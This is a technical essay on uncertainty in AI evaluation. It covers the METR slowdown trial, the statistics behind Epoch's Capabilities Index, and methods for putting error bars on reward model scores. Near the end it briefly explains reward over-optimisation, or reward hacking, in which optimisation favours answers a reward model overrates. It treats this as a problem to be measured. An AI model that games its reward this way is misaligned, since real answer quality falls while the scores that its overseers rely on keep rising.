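Between-study variation cannot be estimated from a single study. In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI tools. This is 0.174 on the log scale, with a standard error of about 0.08. The estimate is more than two standard errors from zero, so the trial is fairly good evidence of a slowdown for those developers, tasks and tools.

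A later reanalysis estimated the average effect across all the trials that researchers might have run with other developers and projects. A random-effects model needs a value of τ to do this. One trial can't provide it, so the reanalysis took it from collections of similar trials, whose effects typically varied with a standard deviation of about 0.22 in medicine and 0.31 in economics. If τ were known to be 0.22, the standard error would grow from 0.08 to √(0.08² + 0.22²), or 0.23, and the probability of an average slowdown would fall from about 98% to 77%.

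The full reanalysis also allowed for uncertainty in τ. The probability of an average slowdown was between 66% and 79%, depending on the prior. With the prior from economics, the 95% credible interval for the average effect ranged from tasks taking less than half as long to tasks taking almost three times as long.

This analysis hardly changes METR's measurement of its own participants. The extra width comes from assuming that trials of AI tools vary about as much as trials of medicines or economic programmes. Trials of AI tools could easily vary more, since the tools change quickly and help much more with some kinds of work than others. Even with τ at 0.22, giving METR's developers an unlimited number of tasks would reduce the standard error only from 0.23 to 0.22, but a second trial of the same size would reduce it to 0.17.

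## Placing models on one capability scale

In the running example, the new model gained 0.20 in log-odds on the quiz, 0.81 on the coding set and 0.65 on the agent suite. The random-effects methods treat that spread as real variation in how much the model improved. But evaluations also differ in how much their scores change for the same improvement. If an improvement that raises the coding score a lot barely raises the quiz score, the three gains may be more consistent than they look, and one number could describe them all.

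Educational testers developed item response theory (IRT) to compare students who had taken different exams. For AI, it estimates the positions of models and benchmarks on a latent (unobserved) capability scale, where those positions predict the models' scores. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI. The index and the paper behind it have used three kinds of error bar, each supporting different claims.

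### Capability, difficulty and slope

The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, with a benchmark in place of the rival answer. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above both. Its expected score on ARC-AGI is 1/(1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)), or 72%. The same formula with WeirdML's slope gives 59%.

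| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability gain needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

The slope depends largely on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an online essay, gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to differences between models near that level but can't separate models elsewhere. If the difficulty varies a lot, the test covers a wider range of models, but the results are noisier because few questions fall at any one level.

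An analyst can also run the formula in reverse. A score of p puts a model at D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α, so a gain in log-odds divided by the slope is a gain in capability. Suppose that results from many other models had given the three evaluations in the running example these slopes:

| Evaluation | Log-odds gain | Slope (invented) | Capability gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | 0.199 | 0.04 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
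| Coding set | 0.811 | 0.10 | 8.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Agent suite | 0.647 | 0.08 | 8.1 points | 5.9 points |

Cochran's Q falls from 7.74 for the log-odds gains to 1.0, so sampling error can easily explain the remaining disagreement. The common-effect estimate is a gain of 6.9 points, with an interval of 3.9 to 9.9. Other slopes could have increased the disagreement, and the interval does not include uncertainty in the slopes used here.

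The developer can't get the slopes from the old and new models alone. Two models and three evaluations give six scores. The formula has two capabilities, three difficulties and three slopes, and convention fixes two of those eight numbers. The remaining six can reproduce practically any set of six scores perfectly, so a perfect fit wouldn't show that a single scale makes sense. The method needs many models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

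### Fixing the zero and the unit

As with reward model scores, adding a constant to every capability and difficulty does not change the predictions. Dividing them all by 10 and multiplying every slope by 10 also leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point or unit, and analysts have to choose both.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, sets its scale by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index puts the same two models at 130 and 150. One unit on the paper's scale therefore equals about 24 index points, and the paper's estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year is equivalent to about 13 index points a year.

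Only the gaps between scores can be meaningfully compared, as Epoch AI also advises users of the index. A model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C.

### Three kinds of error bar

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of a complete table. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The fit used least squares, minimising a loss made up of the total squared difference between actual and predicted scores plus a mild penalty on extreme values. To get a model's error bar, they moved its capability away from the best estimate until the loss had risen by 5%.

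The paper describes this as a sensitivity analysis and states no coverage for the bars. Under the usual regression assumptions, moving an estimate by one standard error raises the squared error by about 1/(N − P) of its total, where N is the number of scores and P is the number of fitted parameters. Here that is 1/(1,324 − 253), or 0.09%. This increase grows with the square of the distance moved, so a 5% rise corresponds to as many as seven standard errors.

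Another drawback of the 5% rule is that it applies to the total loss, so doubling the dataset with scores that fit equally well would double the permitted rise. The error bar for a model with no new scores would become about 1.4 times wider, even though we would know no less about that model.

By September 2026, Epoch AI was publishing a 90% interval for each model. In its analysis of trends in the index, Epoch mentions 500 bootstrap samples, which were probably also used for the intervals for individual models. Refitting the whole scale to each sample gives 500 values per model, and the middle 90% form the interval. Epoch doesn't say in its description whether it resampled benchmarks, models or individual scores. Resampling benchmarks would include uncertainty from the choice of tests, while resampling scores within a fixed set might not.

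| Model | Index | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 109.7 | 101.7 to 114.1 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | none | |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | 140.5 to 157.8 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | none | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |

Qwen3-Max's interval extends 3 points below its index value and 14 points above it, a difference that a symmetrical "plus or minus" figure would not show. This asymmetry suggests that the estimate depends heavily on one or two scores and changes a lot in samples that leave them out.

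In November 2026 Epoch replaced the method again. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, present the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty and to compare models directly. The formula for the expected score is the same, but the new version adds an explicit description of how actual scores scatter around it. If μ is the expected score, the actual score comes from a beta distribution with mean μ and standard deviation

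2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

Each benchmark has its own noise level, σ_b, which is the standard deviation of a model's score when its expected score is 50%. The standard deviation shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If σ_b is 10 percentage points, it is about 9 points for a model expected to score 72% and about 3 points for one expected to score 98%. Least squares, by contrast, treats a 5-point miss as equally serious at 50% and at 98%.

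The fit uses flat priors on capability and difficulty, and partially pools slopes and noise levels across benchmarks. It produces many plausible scales, each with a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. A model's index is its average capability across these scales, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

These intervals don't depend on an arbitrary rise in loss, and they account for uncertainty about every slope and difficulty at once. They seem the best justified of the three, though they can mislead if the statistical model is wrong. A bootstrap interval can also be unreliable when an AI model has only a few scores, much as Bowyer and colleagues found for accuracies on small evaluations.

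A beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch records a perfect score as 99.9%. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index. For example, suppose a benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope and a σ_b of 10 points, and a model answers every question correctly. Taken alone, a recorded score of 99.9% fits best if the model is about 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a recorded score of 99% fits best if it is about 17 points above.

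The model's other scores also constrain the estimate, so the effect on its index should be smaller than that. But the data give no reason to set the limit at 99.9% rather than 99%. A limit that depended on the number of items would be easier to defend, because by Wilson's formula a perfect score on 40 tasks is compatible with a true accuracy of 91%, while a perfect score on 1,000 questions rules out anything below 99.6%.

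### Why the anchors have no interval

GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no uncertainty intervals because Epoch uses them to define the scale. After fitting, Epoch stretches and shifts every plausible scale so that GPT-5 scores exactly 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130. This moves the uncertainty about their scores into the scores of all the other models. The missing intervals therefore don't mean that Epoch knows more about these two models than about others with similar data.

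An approximate formula shows how much each model receives. Let t be a model's position relative to the anchors, with 0 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1 at GPT-5. If every model's position on the unanchored scale has an independent error worth u index points, the standard error of a model that isn't an anchor is

u √( 1 + (1 − t)² + t² )

With u at 1 point, this gives:

| Index value | Standard error |
|---|---|
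| 110 | 2.4 points |
| 130 | 1.4 points |
| 140 | 1.2 points |
| 150 | 1.4 points |
| 166 | 2.2 points |

The error is smallest halfway between the anchors and grows outside them, because a small mistake about the distance between the anchors becomes larger when the scale extends beyond them. Epoch's September intervals roughly follow this pattern, with a narrow interval for GPT-5.1 and much wider ones for LLaMA-65B and Claude Fable 5. The anchors aren't the only cause, and older models may also have fewer scores, or scores on benchmarks that separate them poorly.

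Much of that extra width is irrelevant when comparing two models. If both are near 166, an error in the anchors moves their scores up or down together. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 1.4 points in this example, whereas combining their separate standard errors as if the errors were independent would give 3.1.

With the Bayesian version, an analyst can compare two models by subtracting one's capability from the other's on each plausible scale and looking at the spread of the differences. The share of scales on which the first model is ahead is the probability that it is more capable, given the statistical model. An analyst can't work out this probability from the published intervals alone. In September, GPT-5.5 Pro was at 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9) and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8), but the overlap isn't enough to determine how confident to be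 about their order.

Each model's position also depends on the whole dataset. New scores for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which can shift the positions of models whose own scores haven't changed. Reports that cite a precise index value should therefore include its date.

### One dimension or several

The most basic objection to the index is that a single number can't represent everything a model does well or badly. Ho and colleagues agree that the index is "over-simplified" but defend it by its results. They wanted to see how far the simplest version would go, and it ranked models plausibly. Its predictions had an average R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

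The misses had a pattern, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch now publishes separate indices for particular fields. A mathematics index of 170 means that a model's mathematics scores are what Epoch would expect from a model with a general index of 170. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page of summaries of Barry's research, gives these results from September 2026:

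| Model | General index | Software engineering index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Either model could lead a general index if Epoch changed the mix of benchmarks. The credible intervals don't fully reflect this, because the Bayesian model assumes that the gaps between a model's actual and predicted scores are unrelated across benchmarks. If a model is unusually good at coding and most of its six scores come from coding benchmarks, those gaps will tend to be in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.3 between six equally informative scores, the multiplier for grouped questions is √(1 + 5 × 0.3), or 1.6, so the interval for the model's general capability should be about 60% wider.

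Part of the disagreement is about what capability means. A company might define it as average success on the work it needs done, which the usage-weighted average in the previous section estimates. In IRT, capability is instead the single quantity that best predicts scores across the chosen benchmarks, and benchmarks with steep slopes and little noise get more weight. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much for a model near their shared difficulty, regardless of which one users cared about.

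Someone worried about dangerous abilities might prefer a third definition, the best a model can do with any suitable tools. The three definitions can give different results even without measurement error. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index even if it is very capable in its field, which is a flaw under the company's definition if the company works in that field. The index is most useful for questions about broad progress and is a poor guide to choosing a model for one job.

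Researchers outside Epoch tried to measure several dimensions at once in September 2026. They had added people to the scale, from average adults to committees of experts, and a single number couldn't fit them. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The researchers therefore gave each model and each group of people four abilities. The expected score became

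g + (1 − g) / ( 1 + e^−(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − d) )

where g is the score from guessing, each a is how much a benchmark depends on one ability, and d sets the benchmark's difficulty. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

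The problem of arbitrary units is worse with several axes. Suppose a benchmark depends equally on mathematics and coding, with weights of 1 and 1. An analyst could redefine the first axis as mathematics plus half of coding and set the weights to 1 and 0.5 without changing the predictions. Requiring positive weights rules out some of these alternatives, but many remain.

The data were too sparse to determine the axes, because only 6% of the possible scores existed and the average model or human group had about six scores from which to estimate its four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of axes. The researchers added a rule that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, but the runs still disagreed. All ten runs agreed once the researchers also added a prior that each new release in a family of models is probably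 better than the last one.

But four of the ten runs still reached a second solution, which explained the scores equally well. It put the human groups and 18 older or smaller models in different places, mostly on the agentic axis. With this solution, some forecasts of when AI would overtake people changed by months or even years. The main forecasts used the other six runs. The number of runs that reach a solution is weak evidence of how probable that solution is, so it would be safer to report both sets of forecasts.

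The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis. This is good evidence that model and human performance together have more than one dimension, but not that the axes are exactly these four. The legacy axis is especially doubtful because nobody had run its most characteristic benchmarks on models released after mid-2024.

The researchers also checked calibration by finding where each real score fell within the model's predicted range. Too many fell near the middle, so the ranges were wider than the data required. This could mean that the method is cautious. But if the check used the same scores as the fit, it could also be because the model was fitted to those scores, and the ranges for new scores might be no wider than they should be.

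### Units, item data and saturated benchmarks

Some critics argue that there is no good vertical axis for a graph of AI capability. One extra point on a benchmark may reflect a tiny improvement or an enormous one. An index doesn't solve this, because its intervals depend on modelling assumptions, much as IQ's do. Epoch describes its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That claim depends on the logistic curve. An analyst could stretch the upper part of the scale and adjust the curve to match, which would change the gaps between models but not their predicted scores or order.

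This matters most for claims about speed. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year on the index means that the length of tasks models can complete grows about sevenfold each year. Both descriptions are correct, but a graph of one may give a very different impression of progress than a graph of the other.

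The best reply to the critics is to translate the index into something more concrete. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* pairs index values with actual benchmark scores. For example, GPT-5 mini at a medium reasoning setting has an index of 142, and it scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. These scores are more informative than the index value alone, but they also show how much the meaning of a capability level depends on the test.

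Another objection is that the index uses one total per benchmark, while IRT was designed for answers to individual questions. The totals don't show whether a model solved the hard questions or only the easy ones. A 40-task suite also enters the calculation in the same form as a 1,000-question quiz, even though its score has a much larger sampling error.

Epoch uses totals because its data come partly from developers' reports and outside leaderboards, many of which contain nothing more detailed. The Bayesian version can estimate a larger σ_b for a small benchmark with noisy scores. But σ_b combines variation from the choice of questions, differences in harness and the specialisation of models. An analyst with item data could separate these sources and check whether a few faulty questions caused a surprising result.

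Saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score close to 100%, are a limited problem because the fit automatically gives those scores less weight. With ARC-AGI's slope and a σ_b of 10 points, one score near 50% estimates a model's capability with a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with 4.4 points for a score near 95% and 9.6 for one near 99%. Epoch also includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Old benchmarks are worth keeping because they connect early models to later ones. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch confirms that it uses several of them, including WinoGrande, and that it leaves out models from before 2023 because their data are sparse.

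That defence assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If a tenth of a benchmark's items reject every correct answer, a model that answers every item correctly will score only 90%. With ARC-AGI's slope, the formula places that model only about 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it is. The researchers who built the four-axis version suggest estimating a ceiling for each benchmark, which would help the fit distinguish faulty benchmarks from hard ones.

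When every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, we can tell that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think this probably made their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks too high.

Developers can also train for particular benchmarks or publish only their best results. Epoch limits selective reporting by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards. It has no comparable protection against benchmark-specific training, and says the problem may be worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If so, the index understates how far these models trail the best closed models.

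### Looking for acceleration

A long record on one scale can help show whether AI progress is speeding up. Epoch fits straight lines to the models that had the highest index when they were released. The line for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate for other models was 6 points a year. This comparison depends on the logistic curve but not on the anchors, because any error in the distance between them changes both rates by the same factor. In April 2026, Barry and a colleague also checked other measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three out of four, driven by reasoning models.

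Epoch also calculates a 90% prediction interval for the score of the next model to set a record. It refits the line to each of the 500 bootstrap samples and adds the usual scatter of models around the line. With data up to September 1, 2026, the line for that month was at 165 to 166 and the interval ran from about 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra scored 166. One correct prediction is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that the interval contains new records 90% of the time.

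Those intervals would make a further speed-up hard to notice quickly. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best model would be about 3.5 points above the old line after three months. In early September, the upper limit of the interval was 5.5 points above the line, so one record-setting model would not stand out for nearly five months. A series of models gives more information, and Ho and colleagues reliably detected a doubling within two to three months in simulated data. Their simulations had a single, sudden change of pace, and a gradual change would probably take longer to detect.

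According to the reference notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced its own version of the index in the safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview to track how capabilities develop over time. *Epoch AI*, from the same notes, describes the data as about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. An internal index has two advantages for detecting acceleration. The company can test a model before releasing it, and it can add harder benchmarks as soon as the old ones saturate.

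Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, which makes it hard to place the two groups on one scale. If no model had both, each group would have its own scale, and raising every model and benchmark in one group by 10 points would change no prediction. With only a few models in common, the offset between the groups can be estimated, but it is very uncertain. This is why Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

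The same weakness could produce a false alarm. If Anthropic's newest model suddenly does well on an internal benchmark that earlier models all failed, the model may have improved unusually fast, or the benchmark may have been easier than the failures suggested. Scores on that benchmark alone don't show which. Testing the new model on well-understood benchmarks would help, as would running a range of outside models on the internal ones.

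## Attaching uncertainty to a reward model's scores

A reward model normally gives each answer a single score with no error bar. Training it on different comparisons, or on the same comparisons with different random settings, would have produced a different score, and researchers have several ways to estimate how different. An error bar on a single score is easy to misread because reward scores, like positions on a capability scale, have no natural zero. It can be thirty times as wide as the error bar on the gap between two answers' scores, and only the gap determines which answer the reward model prefers.

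### Ensembles and dropout

The most common method is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and see how much their scores disagree. The members of this ensemble will have learned similar things about an answer that resembles many in the training data, but their scores for an unfamiliar answer depend more on arbitrary details, such as each member's random starting values. The ensemble's score is the average of its members' scores, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of members, as for an average over test questions, would be a mistake because the result would measure how precisely we know the average of many such models, which may itself be wrong.

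Training several complete models takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually vary only part of the model. *RewardUQ* tests two versions of this approach. In one, a frozen language model turns the prompt and answer into an embedding, and 20 small neural networks, called heads, each turn the embedding into a score. Training penalizes each head for moving away from its random starting weights. Where the comparisons carry little information, the heads stay near their different starting points, so their scores differ.

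The other version trains eight low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify every layer of the language model. The members can therefore differ in how they process the text as well as in how they score it. An adapter of the size used in the paper adds about 131,000 weights to a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, which already has 16.8 million.

Dropout gets something like an ensemble from a single model. During training, the software sets a random share of the embedding's values to zero. Developers normally switch this off afterwards, but if they leave it on, the score changes a little each time, and the standard deviation over 20 passes serves as the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* applies it to a language model trained directly on comparisons, a method known as direct preference optimisation. Such a model has an implicit reward for answer y to prompt x:

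c ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + c ln Z(x)

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities of the answer after and before that training, and c is a constant the developer chooses. If c is 0.1 and the answer has become 20 times as probable, the first term is 0.30. The second term is impractical to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The spread from dropout also depends on the share of values set to zero (the researchers tried 1%, 5% and 10%), so it needs checking against real errors before anyone treats it as a standard error.

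### A Bayesian linear head

A linear head multiplies the embedding z by a list of weights θ, so the score is θᵀz. The Bayesian version starts with a prior in which every weight is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/λ. It then finds the most probable weights given the comparisons. The Laplace approximation treats the uncertainty around those weights as a normal distribution whose width depends on curvature. If a small change in the weights would make the recorded choices much less probable, the curvature is steep and the weights are well determined. The curvature matrix is

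H = Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

where the sum covers all training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers, p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, and I is the identity matrix. The variances are then

Score of one answer: zᵀH⁻¹z

Gap between A and B: (z_A − z_B)ᵀH⁻¹(z_A − z_B)

Suppose the embedding were a single number and the training data had 400 comparisons between answers whose embeddings differed by 1, all with predictions near 50%. Ignoring the prior, H is 400 × 0.25, or 100. The score of an answer with an embedding of 3 has a standard deviation of 0.3, the score of one with an embedding of 2 has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.1. For an answer with an embedding of 30, the score's standard deviation is 3. Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, and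 the uncertainty grows fastest in directions where the training pairs rarely differed.

Like earlier work, *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so updating H with new comparisons takes less computation. The factor is never more than 0.25, so leaving it out at least halves the standard deviation when the data outweigh the prior. In the example, 0.3 becomes 0.15. An analyst who wants a real credible interval should keep the factor.

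The formula also assumes the embedding is correct. If the underlying language model represents a confidently stated falsehood and a true statement in nearly the same way, neither a Bayesian head nor an ensemble of heads can reflect this in its uncertainty estimate.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction measures a reward model's errors on answers it did not train on and uses them to set an interval around each new score. Suppose a developer holds out 999 answers with known ratings, sorts the reward model's errors by size, and finds that the 900th smallest is 1.2 points. The 90% interval for any new answer is then its score plus or minus 1.2. If the new answer comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors, so the interval contains its rating at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the reward model is poor,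 though its intervals will be wide.

In this simple version, every answer's error bar has the same width. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the width by training the reward model to predict quantiles of the rating, such as the value that 90% of ratings fall below. For that quantile, the training penalty is 0.9 per point when the prediction is too low and 0.1 per point when it is too high.

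The 11 quantiles form the edges of ten bands, each of which should hold about a tenth of the probability. For each held-out answer, the method counts how many adjacent bands are needed to include the actual rating, always using the narrowest available run of that many bands. If eight bands are enough for 90% of the held-out answers, the interval for a new answer is its narrowest run of eight bands. This interval is wide when the reward model's predicted ratings are spread out.

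The 90% guarantee holds on average across answers. If 80% of the answers were easy, intervals that covered 97.5% of the easy answers and 60% of the hard ones would still satisfy it. Pan and colleagues prove that their intervals approach 90% coverage for nearly every individual answer as the data grow, provided that the predicted quantiles become accurate.

Unlike an ensemble's spread, a conformal interval is meant to contain the rating a person would give. It therefore includes disagreement among raters, and more data won't shrink it to nothing. Conformal intervals also require ratings, whereas most preference data consist of comparisons.

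### Why the gap needs its own error bar

Suppose an ensemble has three members, and each scores two answers to the same prompt:

| Member | Answer A | Answer B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −1.6 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 2.07 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | 2.95 | 2.85 | 0.10 |

All three members give A a probability between 0.67 and 0.71 of being preferred, though their scores for A differ widely. The scores can differ this much because the Bradley–Terry model leaves an additive constant free. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this constant can even be different for every prompt, because the training data only compare answers to the same prompt.

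Combining the two standard deviations as if the errors were independent would give the gap a standard deviation of 4.1, which is 41 times too large. The right calculation is the paired one from the quiz, in which the analyst subtracts B's score from A's within each member and then measures how much the gaps vary.

The free constant also distorts rules that combine the members' scores. Taking the lowest score for each answer would always select member 3's score, only because its constant is the lowest. Subtracting half the variance from each mean, as a penalty for uncertainty, would cut the gap from 0.80 to 0.51, even though the members agree closely on its size.

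To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a centring penalty to the training of each member. For every pair of answers it is

γ (r⁺ + r⁻)²

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and γ is a small number. For member 2 the scores add up to 9.1. With γ at 0.01 the penalty is 0.83, compared with an ordinary penalty of 0.34 for the prediction itself. Lowering both scores by 4.55 removes the centring penalty and leaves the gap at 0.9. If all three members did the same, their scores for A would be 0.40, 0.45 and 0.35, and the standard deviation would fall from 2.95 to 0.05.

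The penalty has to stay small because, when a prompt has three or more answers, every pair of scores can sum to zero only if all the scores are zero. A large γ would therefore shrink real gaps. The penalty also applies only to training prompts, and the members' constants may differ again on new ones. Calculating the standard deviation of the gap directly avoids both problems. If a rule needs a separate score for each answer, an analyst can instead subtract each member's average score for that prompt's answers from its individual scores.

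*RewardUQ* describes centring as crucial and often overlooked, but its search for the best settings chose a γ of zero for the ensemble of heads with three of the ten starting models. In all three cases, the search kept the term that pulls each head towards its starting values. That term probably also stops the constants from drifting far apart.

### Comparing four methods

*RewardUQ* compared the ensemble of heads, the ensemble of adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head under the same conditions. It trained each on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork (77,000) and the set used for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). It started from general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models trained further on about 26 million comparisons. To limit computation, *RewardUQ*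 ran the ensemble of adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. It tested the trained models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences.

Each answer gets an interval, which is its score plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. Good error bars should make a reward model confident when it is right and unconfident when it is wrong, so the researchers combine the two into a ranking score:

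CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

W is the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly, CT is the share on which it is confident and right, and CF is the share on which it is confident and wrong.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, the researchers sort the predicted preference probabilities into bins. If the predictions in one bin give the first answer an average 80% chance of being preferred, and raters preferred it 75% of the time, the bin's error is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these errors, weighted by bin size. The researchers include every pair in both orders because otherwise the preferred answer would always come first.

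The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) is a similar measure for the intervals, but it counts an error only when the observed share violates a bound. If the upper bounds in a bin average 85%, an observed share of 88% adds an error of 0.03, while a share of 70% adds nothing.

Of the four methods, the Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered most. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads both rely on a frozen language model, and they did much better when that model was a Skywork reward model. When the starting model was an ordinary Qwen3 model, adapters and dropout did better because they retrain more than the head. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models.

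The ranking score improved less and less as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. According to the *RewardUQ* project page, every method has an ECE below 0.10 and an EBCE below 0.04. The paper describes these values only as typical and reports that EBCE rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Good calibration figures can hide useless predictions. A reward model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would have an ECE of zero, and intervals wide enough to include every possibility would have an EBCE of zero. The ranking score is supposed to catch such cases, but it has a weakness of its own. Consider two invented reward models that both order 80% of pairs correctly:

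| Reward model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful intervals | 40% | 4% | 0.37 |
| Zero-width intervals | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |

The model without any error bars scores higher, so part of the advantage of starting from a Skywork model could come from ordering more pairs correctly. Accuracy is probably not the whole explanation, because the paper's breakdown shows that the models that started from Skywork also had a better balance of confident right and confident wrong predictions.

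The rule for confidence also ignores the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. Suppose both answers have a standard deviation of u, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. With intervals of two standard deviations, the scores must differ by 4u before the intervals separate. A two-standard-deviation interval for the difference would exclude zero once the scores differ by about 0.9u. The rule therefore understates confidence for methods whose errors are mostly shared between answers. The researchers also multiplied the uncertainty by 2 for dropout and the ensemble of heads but by 0.5 for the Bayesian head, so the ranking of methods may partly reflect those multipliers.

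The finding about starting models is easier to trust because it held across methods and measures. It also reflects the amount of data, since the Skywork models had already been trained on 95 to 420 times as many comparisons as any of the three training sets contained. A developer with a limited budget should probably look for a good existing reward model before choosing a method for estimating uncertainty.

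### Optimising against an uncertain reward

RewardBench tests reward models on a fixed set of answers, but developers use reward models to choose high-scoring answers or train models to produce them. This favours answers that the reward model overrates. If this selection or training goes far enough, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, an effect known as reward over-optimisation and often called reward hacking.

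Accurate error bars on a reward model's scores can become misleading when the scores are used to select answers. Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model's errors are independent, with accurate 95% intervals of equal width. The developer keeps the answer with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. That answer's true quality will be inside its interval only 8% of the time, because the highest score nearly always belongs to an answer with a large upward error. With 16 answers, it will be inside 67% of the time. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty would not change which answer is kept, since the intervals are equally wide. A penalty helps only if the intervals are wider where the errors are larger.

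In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained an ensemble of reward models that started with different final layers. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its errors. Using that uncertainty to choose which comparisons to collect next worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because all came from one pretrained language model.

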